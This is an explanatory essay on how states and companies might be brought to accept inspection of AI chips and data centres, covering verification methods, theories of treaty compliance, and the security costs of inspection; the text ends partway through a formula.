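# How to get states and firms to accept inspection of AI compute

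## What inspectors of AI compute would check

AI compute is the specialised chips that companies and governments use to build and run artificial intelligence, and the data centres that house them. Inspection means letting outsiders examine this compute to find out whether its owners are following a rule. It is one part of verification, the wider work of gathering and judging evidence of compliance. Some verification needs nobody's permission, such as photographing a building by satellite. Inspection needs the owner's consent because it happens inside the building, in the owner's records or on the owner's machines.

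Most of the rules that inspectors would check are still proposals. Some people fear that advanced AI will make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, or will slip out of human control, and they want states to agree on limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. On 28 July 2026, over a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). One relevant set of rules is already in force, the restrictions the United States has placed since 2022 on exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries.

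### Why the rules attach to chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Operators mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks, connect the racks with fast cables and house them in a data centre, a building that needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The chips process huge amounts of text or other data and, at each step, slightly adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up. The largest runs use thousands of chips for months. The same chips can also run the finished model to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference.

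Data and algorithms also go into a model, but they are easy to copy and hard to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make compute easier to regulate: it is detectable, because training draws so much power; excludable, because a seller can withhold chips; and quantifiable, because the arithmetic operations in a run can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already uses this count to place extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train.

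*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the very few firms that can make AI chips: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Someone who monitored those firms could count most new chips as they are made. The count is only a rough guide to danger, though, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given ability.

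### Are the declared chips there?

Suppose a company has declared a data centre with 20,000 AI chips that draws about 20 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, so inspectors would know about the building but not what is inside it.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this would work for chips exported under American rules. Before the visit, the host would send the export licence, a statement of intended use, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff escorts. On the day, it would issue badges and open the server halls. The inspectors would pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the declared list and the host's equipment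 database, and take photographs stamped with time and place.

A small random sample would very likely reveal a large loss of chips. If a tenth of the 20,000 chips were missing, 50 random draws would include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 per cent. If only one in a hundred were missing, 50 draws would include a missing chip about 40 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need roughly 300 draws to reach 95 per cent.

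These checks assume that inspectors can tell a real chip from a dummy. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Non-working replica servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, allegedly stood in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the escorts against the list, test that the machines run and look for tampered stickers. A better but slower check is attestation, in which a switched-on chip proves its identity with the secret key it carries.

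Avellar and Grunewald also describe cheaper versions. Fixed cameras can watch the racks, or an auditor can direct the host's staff around the halls by live video and ask them to hold up a code to show that the video isn't a recording. The exporting government could also demand that the host ship particular chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which is probably too little time to bring a chip back from another country. This group of checks is the closest to ready. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that counting chips and installing cameras could begin immediately.

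### Where are the chips between visits?

Inspectors can also estimate a chip's location over the network. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be at most 300 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area.

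Location verification requires little of the host, only a software update and a network connection, and Avellar and Grunewald class it as not invasive. But it cannot locate a chip packed in a crate. A cheat can add delay to make a chip's position less certain, or use faster private lines to make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can let another machine answer in its place. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

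A version of this check, until now optional, is becoming a condition of sale. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American export auditors, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that declined.

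Serial numbers and signal delays don't reveal undeclared chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It could link 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but it had located the facilities of only 15 per cent. Inspectors would have to compare chipmakers' sales records with the declarations and look for chips that were sold but not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search for hidden sites to fail before other controls do if the forbidden activity comes to need fewer chips, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

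### What are the chips doing?

Suppose a rule allows a company to serve its users but forbids large training runs. Even after confirming that the chips are all present, in the right country and in use, inspectors would still need to check whether the company is using them for a large training run.

Inspectors could infer some of what the chips are doing from electricity use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while serving text to users needs only small groups of chips and sends little data to the outside. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. The host would supply meter readings and network statistics, and perhaps temporary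 access to its code so that inspectors could learn what its ordinary work looks like.

Scher and Thiergart would rather restrict the chips than guess what they are doing. The host might wire them in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and an outside connection that can carry text for users but not the large updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but would not need to see the code. The objection is that researchers are learning to train over slow connections. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

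Closer inspection would require installing outside equipment in the building. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work, and separate sensors that measure power use. They also consider the chips' own security features, which could log activity from the inside. Until engineers develop these methods much further, determined states could probably get around all of them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that add-on devices might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas chips with new built-in features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock. Trials remain small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, with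 taps on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a test bed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes what it finds.

### Does a training run match its records?

A rule might instead permit training under stated conditions, such as a size limit. The host would declare a run, and inspectors would check whether the run it carried out matched the declaration.

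During the training run, the host regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights, along with the data and code that produced it. For each snapshot it gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the file that reveals nothing about the contents but will not match an altered version. Afterwards the inspectors choose some stretches of the run, and the host provides the real files for them. A computer checks the files against the commitments, then repeats the training from one snapshot to see whether it produces the next. The host therefore has to hand over its most valuable files, though only to a machine. Harack, Trager and colleagues would place that machine in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. No such centre exists, and Ansari considers the whole method to be at the research stage.

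Inspectors would then compare the site's computing capacity with the use they can account for. The 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of Nvidia's widely used H100, the site could carry out about 5 × 10^25 operations in that month, five times the European threshold. If checks account for all but 900,000 chip-hours, the remainder allows at most 3.2 × 10^24 operations, too few to cross the threshold. But a host that hid the same number of chip-hours every month would cross it in a little over three months, so inspectors have to carry the unexplained hours forward. They also have to know that no second site is adding to the total.

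### How much is ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified with what existed in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it.

AI Frontiers' commentary argues that an agreement need not wait for better verification technology. It suggests that American and Chinese inspectors could sit inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to work logs, code and internal messages, question staff and walk through the data centres. Scher and Thiergart likewise stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is compatible with the technology being unready, because such inspections depend on what the host lets people see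 rather than on what machines can prove. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres switch back on.

Except for rough location checks, the inspection methods that work today require the most access, and those that would protect the host's secrets are mostly unfinished. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, is a partial exception. It lets agreed code run on private data and release only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China.

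### Who sends the inspectors

An inspector from a treaty body answers to all its members. Several proposals for an AI agency copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A treaty body would probably need all the checks above, including those on training.

Inspectors from a rival state come under an agreement between the two governments, as when American and Russian officers counted warheads at each other's bases. They may be the hardest to fool and the least welcome, because they work for the competitor the host most wants to keep its secrets from.

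The country that exported the chips can make demands without a treaty by writing them into the terms of sale. Its checks are narrower, covering only whether the chips are where the buyer said and who has them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, is responsible for these checks. Its budget is small for the volume of goods it controls, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest having exporting companies or accredited private auditors do much of the work, though no accreditation scheme exists yet.

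In December 2026, no international agreement provided for inspecting AI compute. In April, Ansari had described the proposals as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

### Joining, admitting and complying

A state can join an agreement and admit inspectors but still break the rules. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA into the sites it declared, while it ran a secret weapons programme that the inspectors missed. A company that trains nothing forbidden may still turn inspectors away to protect its designs. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume guilt from refusal, as nuclear practice does, or make refusal an offence in itself. Either would discourage refusal, though an innocent company might still refuse. The subject here is what it takes for a government or a company to let inspectors in.

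## Why states keep or break agreements: two theories of compliance

If a government signed an agreement on AI compute and then turned inspectors away, its partners would have to choose between helping it comply and punishing it. Scholars of international relations have argued about that choice since the early 1990s. The managerial school holds that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of means, and that help and dialogue are the best remedies. The enforcement school holds that demanding agreements last only if states are punished for breaking them. Both schools based their arguments on treaties about trade, pollution and weapons, so applying those arguments to AI compute is an inference.

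### Breaches as problems to solve

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the managerial view its best-known form. In *On Compliance* (1993), they assume that states generally tend to keep the treaties they sign. They concede that nobody can prove this. Counting kept and broken promises would not settle it, because it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because they find it more useful than its opposite for improving compliance.

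One theory is that states tend to keep their agreements, partly because officials have little time. Ministries cannot recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the rule by default, and an official who wants to break it openly has to persuade the others. Consent also makes compliance more likely, because no treaty binds a state that has not agreed to it, and governments work out, and sometimes change, what they want during years of negotiation. Officials also feel obliged to keep a legal promise.

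Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to ambiguous texts, limited capacity and the passage of time. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes leave a point vague because they could not agree on it. Adding detail only partly solves this, since people may look for what a precise list leaves out. If an agreement capped the size of training runs without saying whether later rounds of extra training count towards the total, two governments could in good faith read it differently.

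Capacity matters because the treaties that governments sign often regulate what companies do. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, officials and money. Rich states fail at this too. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments had strong reasons to control such exports. Time matters because large economic changes take years, so a treaty can look worse in its early years than it will later.

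Chayes and Chayes also think that treaties need only keep breaches within acceptable bounds, though they expect stricter standards where security is at stake. Speed limits work this way. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit on interstate highways, and the police mostly let them. The comparison suits rules whose breaches add up slowly, but not a cap on training runs, because a single hidden run could defeat the purpose of the cap.

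Based on their explanation of why states breach agreements, Chayes and Chayes recommend procedures for settling what a text means, technical and financial help, and transparency about what each state is doing. They also recommend persuasion, in which a government under suspicion has to give reasons and other governments examine them, so that honest mistakes are resolved and only deliberate breaches remain. The Soviet Union, for instance, eventually admitted that a radar station in Siberia broke its missile-defence treaty with the United States. In their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty*, quoted in Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* (2002), they go further and say that if they are right about what causes breaches, coercive enforcement is "as misguided as it is costly".

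### Easy treaties and hard ones

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with their agreements, but argue that this doesn't show punishment is unnecessary. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can't judge the value of rehearsals from the number of mistakes until she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

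States choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that states keep any promise they make, or that they promise only what they would do anyway. This is called the selection problem. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) reviewed the later research and found that almost every study of how treaties affect state behaviour faces this problem, and that the statistical remedies are far from perfect.

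Downs and colleagues compare the difficulty of treaties by depth of cooperation, meaning how much a treaty changes states' behaviour from what it would have been without the treaty. They estimate what states would have done from the situation at signing or the trend beforehand, and they admit that both estimates are crude. By this measure, several famous successes look shallow. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the first American and Soviet missile agreements largely allowed what both sides already planned.

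States have usually strengthened punishment as their cooperation has deepened. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade authorised sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, went further in removing trade barriers, and it authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports a review of fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a sanction, a fine or a procedure for imposing one. The correlation between the strength of enforcement and the amount of behaviour change was 0.74.

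That strong correlation does not show that enforcement caused the change, because governments that care most about a problem may be more willing both to change their behaviour and to accept penalties. The managerial school often cites the fact that states rarely punish each other under treaties, but this is no better as evidence. Downs points out that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so punishment would be rare whether enforcement was useless or worked perfectly.

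### How much punishment a promise needs

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries to show the link between depth and punishment. Without a treaty, each country would charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does even better if only the other cuts. A treaty requires equal cuts. If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of rounds, and both return to high tariffs. Each country values a gain in the next round at 95 per cent of the same gain now, a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent.

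A country keeps the treaty if cheating would cost it at least as much as it would earn. Let g be what the treaty gives a country in each round, t the extra it would earn from one round of cheating, and k the number of rounds of punishment. The treaty then holds if

t ≤ g × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^k)

With two rounds of punishment, the sum in brackets is about 1.85, so the threat works as long as one round of cheating earns no more than 1.85 times g. With endless punishment the sum is 19, so even a threat to abandon the treaty can't deter cheating that earns more than 19 times g. Under the model's assumptions, doubling a small cut roughly doubles the benefit g but quadruples the temptation t.

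In a model by Downs and colleagues, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, from 100 to 95, needs two rounds of punishment to deter cheating. Even endless punishment can support a cut of only 37.19 per cent, to about 63, because each country would profit from breaking a promise to cut more. These figures depend on the payoffs they chose and are not predictions about real tariffs. The general lesson is that punishment has to match what the cheat stands to gain, rather than what the victim loses or what would be fair.

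By speeding up detection, inspection allows a deeper agreement with no increase in the punishment. Suppose cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds instead of one. The cheat collects t three times, and the endless punishment starts two rounds later. The largest temptation that the threat can deter then falls from 19 times g to about 6 times g.

Both schools cite the history of oil pollution at sea, which shows detection and punishment working together. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water. Nobody could measure what a captain did in mid-ocean, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 the rule changed to require separate ballast tanks, which any port official could check, and compliance rose to almost 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit the better-designed rule. Downs and colleagues point out that ports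 could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Each account seems to need the other, because a port cannot detain ships for a breach that its officials cannot see. The proposal to wire AI chips in small groups that cannot do large training runs also regulates equipment instead of conduct.

### Who finds out

Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains why some treaties don't need inspectors by asking whether the victims of a breach can easily tell that they were harmed and by whom, and whether their governments want to protect them.

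In trade, the victims of a violation usually know about it and can act on it. An exporter who runs into an illegal quota notices at once and complains to its government, which can take the case to the World Trade Organization. Victims of human rights abuses also know who is harming them, but the culprit is their own government, so campaigning groups have to collect the evidence and publish it. The potential victims of a secret nuclear weapons programme are other states. They very much want to know about it, but it does them no visible harm until someone tests a bomb, so they pay for a central inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

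A forbidden training run would be much like the nuclear case. It harms nobody while it is under way, and the company can keep the finished model to itself. Rival companies might notice a sudden jump in what a competitor's products can do, but only afterwards, and they would not know which data centre was responsible. Employees would know more, and some might report it. Dai doubts that insiders can be relied on in the nuclear field, where governments keep such work highly secret, and notes that South Africa hid its weapons programme from the public for some twenty years.

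By this reasoning, limits on training would need central inspection. But Dai also warns against adding nuclear-style inspection to any regime that seems to be working badly. States have to want the information, and because each would rather have others pay for it, such inspection is easiest to set up when a few states care enough to cover the whole cost.

### Help and punishment in the European Union

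Tallberg studied a system that uses both approaches. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, first helps governments comply by offering money for adjustment, extra time for new members and written guidance on unclear rules. It looks for breaches itself and takes complaints from citizens and companies. When it suspects a breach, it talks informally with the government, and these talks clear up most misunderstandings. If they fail, it sends a formal notice, then a legal statement of the breach called a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the government to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993 the Court has been able to fine governments that ignore its judgments.

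Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent twelve member states 15,577 formal notices. Only 38 per cent of these cases reached a reasoned opinion, and 11 per cent reached the Court. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, of between 6,000 and 264,000 euros a day. The Court had to impose only one fine, on Greece, for dumping waste in Crete.

The breaches had both kinds of cause. Spain refused to carry out rules on air pollution that followed the German model because upgrading its own system would have been expensive, and advice would not have made the upgrade any cheaper. Finland's problem was legal, since the semi-autonomous Åland Islands held some law-making powers that the national government lacked and were slow to use them. Fines would not have given the government those powers. After Finland found a way to deal with this, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996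 to 44 in 1999.

Tallberg concludes that help and punishment work best together. The figures support this, but they cannot show which step persuaded a government, or how many governments would have complied anyway. They also cover only the cases the Commission chose to pursue. Börzel, in *Non-compliance in the European Union*, argues that no data measure the actual level of breaches in the member states. *Law and Order in the European Union*, an analysis of violations from 1978 to 2002, finds that neither school explains why some states commit more of them than others, and that a government's independence from its own parliament has to be part of the explanation. This weakens both schools as theories of which states break rules, but it does less to weaken Tallberg's main finding that governments mostly back down once they are caught.

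The larger difficulty in applying this to AI is that EU members had already accepted a court above them. The United States and China have not, and Tallberg attributes part of the EU's success to institutions that do not belong to any one member. An agreement on AI compute could copy the EU's sequence of help, questions, deadlines and penalties, but it would need a substitute for the Court.

### Unable or unwilling

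When a government keeps inspectors out of a data centre, outsiders cannot tell whether it is unable or unwilling to admit them. One country may lack a law that lets foreign officials into private buildings, a register of chips, and staff who know what the data centre contains. Another may have all three and still refuse. Sanctions will not create a register in the first country, and giving money to the second would reward its refusal and, as Downs warns, might teach other governments that they can gain by not complying.

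Tallberg counts a breach as incapacity only if the central government could not have secured compliance on its own, as in Finland. A government that feels unable to act because an industry objects, but still holds the final decision, counts as unwilling. So if a government reports that its cloud companies refuse inspection, its partners should ask whether it has the legal power to compel them.

A state's record in other areas can also help show whether it is unable or unwilling to comply. Research that Tallberg cites found that EU rules generally met the same obstacles as a country's own laws. A state that really lacks officials should therefore struggle with its own tax or safety inspections too, and its failures should not cluster at the sites that interest inspectors most. Suspicion is reasonable when a government audits its banks and admits nuclear inspectors but says it has no one to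 open a particular server hall.

A government's partners can also test its reasons for not complying by offering to help. If it blames unclear wording in the agreement, they can propose to clarify it. Downs expects a government with an honest doubt to accept quickly, and one that benefits from the vagueness to delay. If it blames a lack of means, they can offer a draft law, software for a chip register or training for the staff who escort inspectors, and see whether it then admits inspectors or raises a new objection. Chayes and Chayes describe this kind of persuasion, in which each answered excuse makes a deliberate refusal harder to hide.

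Simmons describes another kind of evidence, the burdens a government accepts in advance. A government that does not mean to carry out an agreement has little reason to accept heavy burdens to join it. Passing an access law against the opposition of its own technology companies is therefore much stronger evidence than signing, which takes almost no effort.

None of these signs is conclusive. Incapacity is partly a choice. Downs notes that politicians and executives often find the means for oversight once a scandal or a budget crisis has angered the people they answer to. A government can also accept every offer of training and use the time to stall. Deadlines limit the damage, but for AI they would have to be short, because a large training run lasts only months. If a government was still building its register when the run ended, the run would be as well hidden as if the government had refused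 outright.

Some requests need so little capacity that lack of capacity is a poor explanation for refusing them. For example, a government with no trained escorts and no law on inspector access can still ask a company to send a few specified chips to an embassy, or to show an auditor around the building by video.

### How deep a limit on frontier AI would be

An agreement's depth depends on what states would do without it. Without a limit, the leading AI companies would keep training more capable models, and their governments would have strong reasons to let them. A cap or a pause would make them stop. Whoever kept training while its rivals held back could gain a lead in a technology with commercial and military uses. Such an agreement is therefore deep by Downs and colleagues' definition, and the reward for cheating is large. Nobody has measured that reward, so this claim is based on the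 definition and the evident competition between the companies.

Other AI agreements would be shallow, in that nobody would gain by breaking them. Examples are a common format for chip serial numbers and a telephone line for reporting accidents. These agreements may be worth having and are probably easier to reach, but even perfect compliance with them would be weak evidence that states would also comply with a cap on training.

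The same cap can be deep for one state and shallow for another. A country with few AI chips gives up nothing by promising not to do a training run it could not have done anyway. If 150 states joined and 148 admitted inspectors, the compliance rate would be 99 per cent even if the other two owned most of the chips.

Impatience makes the problem worse, because punishment in later rounds deters only a government that cares about those rounds. A government that expected an early lead in AI to be decisive would care less about them. If it valued the next round at 80 per cent of the present one instead of 95, endless punishment in the tariff model could deter a temptation of at most 4 times g, down from 19 times g. An agreement would then need quicker detection, or a penalty that is faster and harsher than ending the agreement.

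An agreement's depth can also shrink. Downs and colleagues grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If companies and governments feared what the next models might do, a cap would require them to give up less. The managerial remedies would then achieve more than they would now.

Inspection has its own depth, separate from that of the rule being checked. A government may welcome a cap that binds its rival and still hate having foreigners in its data centres. Letting someone count chips in a building whose address is already public is a small departure from normal practice, while handing over a model's weights so that a machine can repeat part of the training is a very large departure, even for a company that has trained nothing forbidden. What it takes to win acceptance therefore depends on what the inspectors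 ask to see as well as on the limit they are checking.

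## What inspection costs the inspected, and how the cost can be cut

Inspectors see more than they came to check, which gives even an innocent host a reason to refuse them. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run in a data centre also learns how the building gets its power, who rents the chips and how the engineers work, all of which a rival could use.

### Enough access, but not too much

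Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Two states that both held back could keep the same balance of power and save money, and the usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors, so the fear alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare.

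In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. In each period a secret attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still notices it with probability τ, which rises with the access its inspectors have. Both sides learn of a successful attempt at once, so cheating ends the agreement with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside the cost of trying and the discounting of later gains, the first state keeps the agreement if

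[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × V ≥ λ × W

V is the most the agreement can give that state beyond what it would have without one, and W is what a successful attempt would add on the same scale. With V at 10, W at 40 and λ at 0.1, inspectors have to notice at least a third of the failed attempts. If the state can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, they have to notice at least three quarters. These made-up numbers show why quick cheating calls for close inspection. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum share that inspectors have to notice the transparency requirement.

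The security requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. Past a certain level, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack, or arm against what it has seen, than keep the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. If verifying compliance takes more access than this limit allows, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if access revealed nothing of military use, there would be no limit and the two states could always agree, however great the temptation to cheat. The proof assumes that inspectors could see everything if the host let them, and that inspecting costs next to nothing.

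Their clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

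States sometimes resist inspection to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France found out, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers were able to limit battleships in those years because battleships take years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them without anyone's consent.

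The records in these cases show officials weighing what inspectors would learn, which is good evidence that this worry mattered in those talks. It is weaker evidence about arms control in general, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and talks may fail for many other reasons.

### Three visits or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than any seismological finding, and for Moscow each extra visit was also another chance for spies.

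The treaty that the two governments signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which needed visits to verify. The gap of four visits was not the only obstacle to a wider ban, since the two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. But the outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the states banned only the tests they could check for from a distance.

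Both sides of the domestic debate over a nuclear test ban used doubts about detection to argue their case. A cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Research narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, about how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect and how soon.

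Daley also thinks the dispute could become self-reinforcing. A host that fears spying hands over less data. The other side is then less sure of compliance, and its sceptics demand closer inspection, which makes the host more afraid. Better analysis software may not help, because tools that are good at spotting a forbidden run in a set of records are also good at extracting secrets from them.

### What a data centre gives away

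The most serious risk of inspection for an AI company is that someone steals a model. A spy who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas one who sees inside a missile factory still has to build the missile. A thief might need to compromise only one device (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Counting chips carries almost none of this risk, while repeating part of a training run carries a great deal.

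Even if no files leak, an inspector who reads training code or questions engineers may remember the techniques that let a company get a better model out of the same chips. Daley adds that data on how the chips are connected and how busy they are could show how a leading laboratory organises its work, how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A government with less working capacity than its rivals believe would be in the same position as Britain between the wars.

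A visit also makes a site easier to attack, because inspectors would learn which power lines and cooling equipment it cannot run without, and perhaps which halls are used for military work. Coe and Vaynman see the same concern in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which opened reactors and centrifuge plants to close monitoring but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets.

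At a cloud company, an inspection device that copies the traffic between chips would also copy customers' data, which might include medical records or a competitor's unreleased product. The customers have not agreed to that, and contracts or privacy law may forbid it. Even an inventory of chips is a trade secret, since competitors could use it to judge how fast the company can grow.

How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what else is in the building. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large and hard to mistake for anything else, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in factories full of unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centres resemble both. They are large and draw a lot of power, but the same chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

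### Suspicion of the chips themselves

Inspection by device creates a different fear, that the device has undisclosed functions. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for China to fit American export limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off-switches. Over the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told the largest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

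China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security worry may have been partly a pretext. The episode still matters for inspection. American officials see a chip that reports its location as a way to catch smugglers, but Chinese officials see it as a foreign device inside a Chinese data centre and worry that its software might do something else after the next update.

A supplier's denial does little to remove the fear of a hidden weakness, because weaknesses are hard to find even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They add that physical defences, such as the casing that protects a chip from tampering, are harder to check than encryption because the science behind them is less developed.

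### When a state accepts

A government that weighs these costs against what other states offer or threaten will accept inspection when

qR + sS + M > C + G

The letters stand for the following:

- R is the reward for admitting inspectors, such as a supply of chips, and q is the chance that the reward arrives.
- S is the penalty for refusing, such as a trade ban, and s is the chance that anyone imposes it.
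- M is the value of seeing others inspected, which matters most between rivals.
- C is the cost of access, meaning all the exposure described above.
- G is the gain from forbidden activity that the state would have to give up.

The state must also be able to host inspectors, because rewards and threats can't make up for missing laws, records or staff. The same condition applies to a company, though the cost of inspection, C, may be very different for the company and its government. For example, a ministry that would receive the chips may accept inspection even though the inspected firm would lose its secrets.

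The condition helps separate the inducements and show how they trade off, although nobody can measure its terms precisely and it treats a divided government as a single careful decision-maker. All the terms are the state's own estimates, so China's C went up in 2025 if its officials believed that Nvidia's chips contained hidden functions, whether or not the chips did.

Rearranging the condition shows how large a reward has to be:

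R > (C + G − sS − M) / q

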